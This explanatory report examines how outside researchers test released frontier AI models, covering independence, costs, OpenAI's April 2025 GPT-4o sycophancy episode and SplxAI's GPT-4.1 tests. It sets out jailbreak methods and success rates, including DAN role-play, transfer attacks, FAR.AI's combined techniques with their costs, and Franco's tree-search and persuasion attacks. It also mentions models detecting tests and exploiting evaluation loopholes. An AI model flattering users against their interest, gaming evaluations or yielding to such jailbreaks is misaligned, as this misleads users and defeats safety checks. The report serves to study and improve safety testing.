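# Testing of released frontier AI models by unaffiliated researchers: what it has found and what it cannot see

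## Who tests released models without an agreement, and what they can reach

Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, develop them and sell access to the public. Before a launch, the company tests the new model, sometimes with invited outsiders, and usually reports this pre-release testing in a document called a system card. Once the model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it. Academics, journalists, security researchers and many hobbyists do so, mostly without any agreement with the developer.

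Pre-release testing has become harder to do well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after launch. Later testers could find what was missed and can take as long as they like, but they are limited in what they can examine.

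### One request, step by step

A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some companies publish their weights, and then anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, pointed out in *Security Stress Test* that the developer cannot patch those copies afterwards. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the weights stay on the company's servers and the public reaches the model through a chat product or an API. A chat product is a website or app where a person types and the model replies. An API is a paid interface through which a customer's own program sends text to the model and receives its output. Most large-scale testing runs through the API because a program can send a hundred thousand questions, far more than a person could type.

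When a student asks a chat product how bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, the company's software first combines the question with other text, including earlier turns of the conversation and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model gives more weight to than the user's words. The company writes the system prompt for a chat product, but customers using the API can usually write their own. Next, the text may be screened by a safeguard classifier, a separate automated system that blocks requests it classifies as dangerous. Questions about drug-resistant bacteria are the kind it is designed to detect.

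If the question passes, the model often writes out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers. The company can run further monitors over that reasoning, or over signals inside the model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommended this in *AI Security Leaderboard* after testing seven closed models for FAR.AI. Another classifier may then check the answer. The student receives an answer, a refusal or a notice that the system has blocked the request. Some companies instead use a fallback, in which a weaker model answers the blocked request.

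The student sees the question and whatever comes back. An API customer sees a bit more, because they write the system prompt and control some settings. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the scores a model gives to each possible next word or word fragment. Neither user can see the classifiers' thresholds or the internal signals, and often they can't see the raw reasoning either. So when an answer is missing or poor, they may be unable to tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, declined because of its training, or never received the question.

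*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the access that outside evaluators might have into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can query the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, and white-box access opens everything. Ordinary customers have less than black-box access as the paper defines it, because that level includes a version of the model without its harmlessness training, the raw reasoning, and the ability to switch classifiers off. The paper lists people who can test only the commercial product in a row below all three levels, under "no external access before deployment".

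A tester also needs to know which version of a model answered, because companies revise their models. API customers can often request a snapshot, which is a fixed, named version of a model's weights and settings, while chat users generally get whatever the company is serving that day. Charnock and colleagues note that nobody else can properly repeat a test without lasting access to the same version.

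### Four tests of affiliation

An unaffiliated tester is someone who tests a public model with ordinary customer access and whose findings the developer has no right to approve. "Independent" and "third-party" are much looser terms. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside evaluations typically happen because a company has opted in or is paying, and that the company controls the terms in both cases. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their labs with "employee-like" privileges, and these evaluators also count as "independent". Four separate criteria are more useful than that word for classifying evaluators.

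An agreement here means a contract about the testing itself, covering its scope, its timing and what the tester must keep confidential. The terms of service don't count, because every customer accepts them, but they may forbid some kinds of testing, which creates a legal risk for testers.

A developer may have the right to approve or cut a report before publication, or it may only see the report early. Before FAR.AI published its July 2026 ranking of model safeguards, Timm and colleagues sent the companies an unredacted version for factual corrections, which gave them much less control than a veto would. For evaluators who work inside a company, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists full editorial control and avoiding significant commercial ties among its minimum conditions.

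It is harder to set a rule for financial ties. Many of the people best qualified to examine frontier models own shares in the companies that make them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. It recommends instead that a lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company under audit and that everyone else involved should disclose theirs. Free use of a model is also a financial tie. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classes a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, but classes credits from a provider as only partly controlled, because the provider can withdraw them.

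The last criterion is whether a tester has access that customers don't, such as to an early version of the model or its raw reasoning. The nonprofit METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, had this kind of access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw reasoning.

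A tester is unaffiliated if the developer gives them no special access and has no say over what they publish. A contract or payment doesn't by itself make a tester affiliated, but it often brings one of those conditions, so readers should know about any contract or payment. The table applies these two tests to typical cases.

| Tester | Agreement about the testing | Developer's say over publication | Money or equity from the developer | More than customer access |
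|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, or journalist with an ordinary account | No | No | No | No |
| University group | Usually no | Usually no | Sometimes free credits | Usually no |
| Security firm | Usually no | Usually no | Usually no, but it sells protection | Usually no |
| METR, working with developers | Yes | Some redaction | Free tokens | Yes |
| METR, testing after release on its own | No | No | Free tokens | No |
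| FAR.AI, consulting before release | Yes | Often, through confidentiality terms | Usually fees | Yes |
| FAR.AI, public ranking | None reported | Advance look only | Possible fees from other work | No |
| Bounty hunter in a private programme | Yes | Depends on the terms | Rewards | Sometimes |
| Reviewer with a pre-launch copy | Usually an embargo | Usually timing only | Free use | Yes |
| Amazon's researchers, testing Claude | Not for the testing, as far as is known | Unclear | Employer invests and resells | Unclear |

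METR and FAR.AI each have two rows because affiliation depends more on the piece of work than on the organisation. METR occasionally evaluates models after release without their developers' involvement, and those reports count as unaffiliated, while its work inside companies does not, however candid the result. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its policy for handling what companies share, which has six levels of confidentiality.

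FAR.AI accepts money from for-profit AI developers, but its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, caps it at 10% of total revenue. FAR.AI may sign confidentiality agreements that keep it from discussing its tests of unreleased models, but it promises never to sign away its freedom to comment on public ones. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI reported that it had worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5. About a year later, it ranked OpenAI's public models against those of three competitors, using APIs available to any paying customer. The ranking did not depend on the developers for access or approval. Still, a group that hopes for more consulting work might go easy on a client, and the 10% cap only partly addresses that concern.

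Security firms present the reverse problem, because they sell protection against the weaknesses they report and so gain when models look unsafe. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed frontier models for Cisco, and F5 Labs (2026) publishes monthly security rankings of models. All four tests concern ties to the developer, so none would catch this conflict of interest. The best safeguard is probably to publish the method in enough detail that someone with nothing to sell can repeat it.

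Whether a bounty hunter counts as unaffiliated depends on the programme's terms. A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw. For AI models the flaw is often a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced an invite-only programme, and in its successor participants attacked the safeguard classifiers on Claude Opus 4. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its general safety bounty but runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk, for which researchers apply. Participants in these two Anthropic programmes and in OpenAI's private campaigns have an agreement with the developer. Anthropic has also opened a programme to which security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Someone who finds one using an ordinary account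 was unaffiliated while looking for it, whatever terms they accept when they submit it.

Reviewers who get a model before launch fail the access test while their early access lasts, but pass if they later test the model through a paid account. Amazon's researchers, whose report on Claude Fable 5 figured in a dispute in June 2026, are harder to classify. Amazon invests in Anthropic and resells its models, which gives it a reason to keep quiet about their faults, but it also builds its own models and so has a reason to publicize those faults. If the researchers used ordinary access and Anthropic had no say over the report, they meet the definition, though readers should be told about the conflict of interest.

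### What outsiders bring, and who pays

Invited testers are usually short of time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. Unaffiliated testers can continue for as long as the model is on sale, and there are far more of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thousands of people willing to take part, many more than any company employs or hires for testing.

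Hobbyists and ordinary users, who pay for their own subscriptions, try most of the things that no test designer would think of. Journalists can trace a failure to the people it affected, with their employer covering the expense. University groups and public institutes have salaries and grants that let them work methodically. Franco (2026), at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran an automated campaign against two Anthropic models with 7,826 distinct harmful requests, and counted a jailbreak only when a majority of three judge models confirmed it. Security firms employ people who attack systems for a living, and publicity helps pay their salaries.

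Specialist knowledge is scarcer, and testers often have to buy it. FAR.AI had two outside experts rate each of 180 requests in its ranking for technical plausibility and potential for harm. Language is another kind of expertise. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that African researchers often supplied the data, languages and tasks while institutions elsewhere controlled the infrastructure. In these cases, control over an evaluation's design without control over the resources it ran on produced at most partial independence.

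Those resources are getting expensive. In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described evaluators facing soaring compute costs and shrinking test windows. The shorter windows affect only invited testers, some of whom had days instead of weeks and shared a single rate-limited connection to the model, but the cost of a serious test affects everyone. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

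The cost of testing depends on what the tester wants to know. Looking for jailbreaks can be cheap. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a reliable one at under $300 for two of the four leading models compared, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Measuring how well a model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools, costs far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running nine models through nine agent benchmarks costs about $40,000 for a single run, and roughly $320,000 for the eight repetitions needed to make the results statistically credible. Testers can cut older question-and-answer benchmarks to a hundredth of their size and still rank models in nearly the same order, but they can cut agent benchmarks only by a factor of two to three and a half. According to the article,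 academic groups and journalists now run out of money before they run out of technical ideas.

A small budget also tends to make outside testers underestimate a model's ability, which is the more serious error when the capability is dangerous. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that an agent's score rises as testers allow it more computing power. If the money runs out while the score is still rising, the tester has measured only a lower bound on the model's ability.

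Researchers can reduce their costs by accepting free credits from the developer, but this raises the question of whether they are still unaffiliated. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators who depend on voluntary access to private models "have to stay on their good side". Free credits for public models create a milder form of this dependence. METR still makes significant use of free tokens from the companies whose models it tests, even though it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

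## How to tell whether pre-release testing missed something

When an outsider reports a problem with a released model, the developer's testing may have missed it. The developer may also have known about it and told either customers or nobody. Sometimes a later update introduced the problem, and sometimes the developer denies that there is one. The table lists the evidence that would place a finding in each of these five classes. "Known" means that the developer's staff or invited testers had identified the problem before release, whether or not senior managers had heard about it.

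| Class | What happened | Evidence that would place a finding here |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Nobody testing the model before release identified the problem | A post-mortem in which the developer admits this, ideally with its test records from before launch |
| Disclosed | The developer knew and told the public | A system card or launch note describing the same problem at about the same severity |
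| Known but undisclosed | The developer knew and released the model without saying so | Internal messages from before launch, leaked documents or sworn testimony |
| Arose later | An update or a new kind of use created the problem | The launch snapshot passes a test that a later snapshot fails, or the failure needs conditions that began after launch |
| Disputed | The developer and the tester disagree about whether the finding is real, new or serious | Public statements from both sides, with nothing yet that settles the matter |

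The main evidence is when the developer knew about a problem. If a system card describes the problem, the developer knew about it by release. Users can still rediscover it and announce it as new. In April 2025, for example, users were excited that OpenAI's o3 model could work out where a photo was taken, but a researcher would have to check OpenAI's earlier documents before concluding that testing had missed this ability. A problem's absence from the card is much weaker evidence, since the developer may never have run the test or may have left out the result. A patch proves only that the developer knew about the problem by the day it issued the patch.

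Developers have reasons to slant their post-mortems. A company may reduce its legal exposure by saying it didn't know about a problem before release, or make its testing look better by saying it did. Admissions that embarrass the company therefore deserve more trust than the rest of the account.

Sworn testimony is stronger evidence, though often about a slightly different question. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) describes a deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Murati testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Her testimony helps establish whether a review took place, but not what it would have found.

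A legal complaint contains only allegations. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of GPT-4o testing into one week. Any internal records the case produces could change how findings about GPT-4o are classified.

Disputes are often about severity. In June 2026, for example, people who agreed that someone had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 could still disagree about whether the jailbreak mattered.

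### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI published two post-mortems within about a week, which make this one of the best documented failures of pre-release testing.

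The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

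Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the model even more sycophantic.

Before launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which score the model's answers to fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. But none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas sycophancy harms people who use the product as intended.

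OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said users preferred the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. These tests were badly suited to catching this fault because they measured approval and usage. OpenAI's training had already put too much weight on approval, so a more flattering model would tend to score better.

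The only warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who talk to each new model before launch in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company went with the favourable numbers over these impressions.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. It started restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later, about five days after the rollout began.

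In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the episode on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and did not mention its testers' doubts. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin". The second post-mortem, published on 2 May, added the account of the vibe checks, and Willison compared it to a good report on a service outage. Someone who had read only the first post would probably have concluded that testing had simply missed the problem.

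In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times investigation that, according to a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, the team had said HH felt off. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy before the release. These accounts seem to conflict with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. They could both be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but only the messages would show whether it did.

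Even the date when the problem began is unclear. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a series of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. The version that OpenAI restored in April dated from late March, and Altman described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. The rollback therefore removed the worst version but left a milder form of the problem.

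So which class does the episode belong in?

- There is a decent case for "missed", because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and wrote that it had failed to catch the problem.
- The Slack channel, if the employees remember it correctly, points to "known but undisclosed".
- Measured against GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, the problem arose later. The April update had its own round of testing, though, so this doesn't excuse the decision to release it.
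- "Disclosed" is a poor fit. The Model Spec told the public that OpenAI's models should not be sycophantic, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025), but it contained no warning that this version was.
- Nobody seriously disputes the behaviour itself. The remaining dispute is over what OpenAI's staff knew.

Most plausibly, OpenAI's testers noticed the symptom, but its measurements did not detect it and its managers trusted the measurements. That was as much a failure of decision-making as of detection. More pre-release testing of the same kind might have changed nothing, and outside testers added more public pressure than knowledge.

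OpenAI's promised changes fit this diagnosis. It said it would treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI later reported, in a system card addendum for GPT-5.1, that its standard pre-release checks now covered emotional reliance and signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Published results like these make it easier to classify similar findings in future.

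### GPT-4.1 and the missing baseline

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, ten days before the sycophantic update, and at first offered it only through the API (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). It published no system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A security company then tested the model and presented its results as making up for the missing card.

SplxAI's *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in a mock financial adviser chatbot with a long system prompt designed for GPT-4o. Each model faced more than 1,000 attack scenarios, in categories including data theft, phishing and requests unrelated to finance. With prompts based on the GPT-4o version, GPT-4o carried out about 9% of requests outside the chatbot's job, and GPT-4.1 carried out nearly 30%. SplxAI's explanation is that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally, so it is more likely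 to need an explicit rule against tasks, such as writing code, that GPT-4o infers are outside a financial adviser's job.

The researchers then lightly edited the prompt to follow OpenAI's guide for the new model, which made the results worse. When they wrote a new prompt from scratch, GPT-4.1 rejected most of the attacks. One of the researchers, Dominik Jurinčić, told CyberScoop that this took four to five hours (*Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*). Customers who switched models without rewriting their prompts were therefore exposed, but much of the weakness was fixable.

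An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI missed the problem without the results the company had at launch. OpenAI knew that GPT-4.1 was more literal, because it said so in the prompting guide, which came out after the launch announcement. If it had also measured how often the model strayed from a customer's instructions, it knew about the problem and disclosed at most part of it; otherwise, it may have missed it. OpenAI could also dispute that this was a safety problem, and its spokesperson referred CyberScoop to a policy that gives priority to "severe" harms.

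When OpenAI later brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported safety results that included a score of 0.71 for resolving conflicts between the system prompt and the user's messages. SplxAI had tested something similar. But a score published after a launch doesn't show that the developer had it beforehand. SplxAI's evidence is also hard to check, because the company treats its full list of scenarios as intellectual property.

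### Which findings become public

Published findings show that a failure is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. A security firm has little to gain by reporting that it found no way to misuse a model, and a journalist can rarely build a story on a test that found no problems. If a hundred groups test a new model and only five find a way to misuse it, readers will probably hear mostly from those five.

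Selection can also happen within one study. SplxAI put the threefold increase in misuse near the top of its report, and CyberScoop put it directly under the headline. Both reported further down that the new prompt stopped most attacks. SplxAI also wrote in its summary that swapping the models alone more than doubled the failures, while it gave a threefold increase for the same comparison in the body of the report.

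Striking transcripts spread for much the same reason. People passed on the soggy cereal cafe because it was funny and took seconds to read. Nobody shared the conversations in which the updated GPT-4o gave sensible business advice, and only the developer could count them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI examined a statistical sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Only OpenAI could have produced that estimate. The two figures measure different things, and neither shows how many crises ChatGPT caused.

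Developers also choose what to release from such records. The gap between OpenAI's two post-mortems shows how much that choice can matter. Staff could fill in what a company leaves out, but they may fear for their jobs. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, researchers OpenAI had dismissed warned that others would now be afraid to raise concerns. Courts and regulators, unlike journalists, can compel disclosure. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for material including records on sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

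Outsiders' findings also leave out some problems for a less suspicious reason, which is that the developer found and fixed them before launch. A count of problems discovered after release therefore includes the failures of pre-release testing but leaves out most of its successes.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison of the two kinds of testing would require both groups to test the same snapshot with the same safeguards on. They would need to agree in advance on what counts as a problem and how to judge its severity. Each would have to log its hours, spending and every test, including those that found nothing. The developer would also have to deposit its results with a third party before launch, so that it couldn't later change its account of what it knew.

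With such records, researchers could estimate how many problems both groups had missed. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Say the developer finds 40 problems, outsiders find 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The outsiders found half of the problems on the developer's list, which suggests that they find about half of all problems, so their 30 would imply a total of about 60. Together the groups found 50, leaving about 10 that both missed. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that all problems are equally easy to find. Both groups will tend to find the easy ones, so the number of missed problems is probably higher than the estimate.

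The comparison would also have to account for scale. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a developer that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If each user has one conversation a week, around 500 will encounter it in the first week. It would be unreasonable to blame pre-release testers for missing every failure that rare. The sycophancy of the April update is harder to excuse this way, because users noticed it almost immediately and some of OpenAI's own testers had noticed it too.

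## Jailbreaks: what outside testers have found and how it is measured

People outside the AI companies have published jailbreaks since soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the early ones were role-play prompts, which users wrote by hand and shared online. These prompts asked the chatbot to play a character with no rules, and in that role it often answered questions it would otherwise have refused. The best-known character was DAN, short for "do anything now".

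In 2023 Zou and colleagues automated the search for jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Working on open models, whose weights they could examine, they computed strings of near-gibberish that made the models comply with harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT, so keeping a model's weights secret was not enough to protect it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as an example of a transfer attack, in which the attacker uses one model to prepare an attack on another.

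These old tricks now rarely work on the best-defended models. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested six fixed disguises, including DAN-style role-play and simple encodings. They produced 80 harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 from Claude Fable 5, in 46,956 attempts on each.

Newer methods have done better, sometimes very quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after red-teaming it, which means having people attack the model to find its weaknesses. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*, an OpenAI spokesperson said this work totalled about 5,000 hours, and at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken the model within a day of its release. Two security firms, NeuralTrust and Tenable, said they had obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail in three or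 four messages. SPLX, which had tested GPT-4.1 a few months earlier, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and scored GPT-5 at 13.6% for safety with no safety instructions in the system prompt and 57.1% with basic ones.

These attacks don't show that the 5,000 hours were wasted. Instructions for a Molotov cocktail are easy to find elsewhere, and *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an industry rating scheme that judges a jailbreak's severity partly by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. OpenAI had also disclosed in its system card that GPT-5 did about as well as o3 and GPT-4o on a standard jailbreak benchmark. It isn't public whether OpenAI's testers had seen these particular attacks.

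Measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes is now more useful than showing that a model can be jailbroken. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 expresses that effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million valid ways. They tested 1,000 combinations that the software chose at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together by hand.

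The requests covered five danger areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each area had 72 requests, half of them technical and half plainly malicious. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each one on eight requests per area. If a combination worked on at least half of those, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they ran it on all 72. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area.

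| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one area, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more efficiently. Someone who already knows which techniques tend to work would therefore pay much less than the average cost in the table.

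Some of the difference between models probably comes from the filters around them. Timm and colleagues also sent the requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the API rejected them before the model wrote anything. Anthropic's API rejected all of them for Fable 5. All four companies' APIs rejected at least 80% of the biology requests, and biology was the only area where random search found no universal jailbreak for any model. The APIs for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected none of the explosives requests. But early filtering can't fully explain the difference, because OpenAI's API rejected under 3% of chemical requests and GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreak in that area. The model's own refusals or later checks must have stopped the rest.

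### What the prices mean

The average cost of a jailbreak is the cost of testing one combination divided by the share of combinations that work. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 combinations (6.3%) worked, at an average of $58 per jailbreak, which implies total spending of about $3,650, or $3.65 per combination. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% worked, at an average of $278 per jailbreak, which implies about $5 per combination. Testing a combination therefore cost about 1.4 times as much on Gemini as on Grok, while the success rate on Grok was 3.5 times as high. Testing each combination took at least 40 requests, so a single attempt cost at most about 9 cents on Grok and 13 cents on Gemini.

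These averages are a poor guide to what an attacker would spend, and Timm and colleagues give a better estimate in an appendix. An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, but if many of the 63 are clustered as minor variations on the same idea, a random search will usually take longer to find the first one than the average implies. The attacker also has to check that a promising combination works reliably. They calculate that it takes 103 attempts to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.

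After both corrections, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology and assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and screens combinations cheaply before checking them in full. The ranking of the models doesn't change, but some of the claims in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* look weaker. The announcement listed cyber as Grok's weakest area, at $24. The corrected cost is $206, the highest of Grok's four areas, and a Gemini jailbreak no longer costs less than $300 in any area.

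The tests found no universal jailbreaks for two of the models, but some may still exist. If a share p of all combinations worked on Fable 5, the chance that 1,000 random combinations would include no working one is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so finding none can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a success rate of up to 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tries. If the 1,000 were representative of a pool of 100 million combinations, up to 300,000 combinations in that pool could be working jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures add some reassurance, since the same combinations worked so well on the other two models.

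FAR.AI used the rule of three to calculate a minimum price of about $14,200 for a universal jailbreak wherever it had looked for one and found none. Because the figure is the same for every such model and area, including biology on Grok 4.5, it can't show whether Fable 5 is better defended than GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement's "more than a hundredfold" spread is also hard to interpret, because $58 is an uncorrected average and $14,200 is a lower limit. On the appendix's figures, that limit is about 69 times Grok's price in cyber and 24 times Gemini's. The real spread could be much larger, or infinite if no such jailbreak exists.

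### Adaptive attacks and the three Claude models

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker rewrites the prompt in response to each refusal. These can be especially effective against well-defended models, but running them for 1,500 combinations would have been too expensive. A model that passes FAR.AI's test could therefore still be jailbroken by a persistent attacker.

Franco did test adaptive attacks, using his 7,826 harmful requests. The first version of his study covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. He later added the newer Fable 5.1 and replaced his three judge models with five from different companies. One of the original three had confirmed 99–100% of the answers it judged as jailbreaks, so one more vote was almost always enough for a majority. A jailbreak now counts only if at least four of the five judges agree.

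All three Claude models faced two kinds of attack. In tree search, an attacker model writes several versions of a request, keeps the ones that seem closest to working and rewrites them. In persuasion, the attacker model rewrites the request once, adding a convincing justification, and doesn't receive the reply. Each Claude model faced 15,652 attempts, based on the same set of requests.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
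|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share of attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst. It produced 856 more confirmed jailbreaks than Fable 5, and 564 of those, about two-thirds, came from persuasion. It was most vulnerable on requests about psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. But it did better than Fable 5 on child-safety requests in tree search, where the success rate of attempts fell from 10.17% to 5.49%.

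Fable 5.1 also answered more often. An empty reply can't be harmful, so a model that never answered would get a perfect score. Removing unanswered attempts eliminates most of Fable 5's apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 against tree search, leaving it barely more resistant. For persuasion, removing them makes little difference to the gaps between models.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) addresses this problem with a safety index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. A developer therefore can't top the ranking by making a model refuse everything. Franco's study included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether Fable 5's silence also inconvenienced ordinary users.

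A more serious problem is that Franco changed the attacking model between rounds. He attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a version of Qwen3 that had its refusals removed. By the time he tested Fable 5.1, stronger attackers were available, and he used a similar version of the newer Qwen3.8. Some of the apparent decline could therefore come from a better attacker.

Franco argues that the difference between the attackers can't explain most of the gap. He expects a stronger attacker to help about equally with every kind of attack, whereas the gap was very large for persuasion and, he writes, zero for tree search among answered attempts. But his own table shows tree-search rates of 9.74% and 12.07%, so that gap wasn't zero. His expectation isn't very convincing either. Persuasion depends on a single message, so the attacker's writing skill could matter more there than in tree search, where a clumsy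 first attempt can be improved. He has two better arguments. The two attackers are close in size and come from the same family, and a stronger attacker shouldn't have made child-safety attacks less successful.

Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but how much easier is quite uncertain. Franco could settle the question by attacking Fable 5 again with the newer Qwen model, which he hasn't done.

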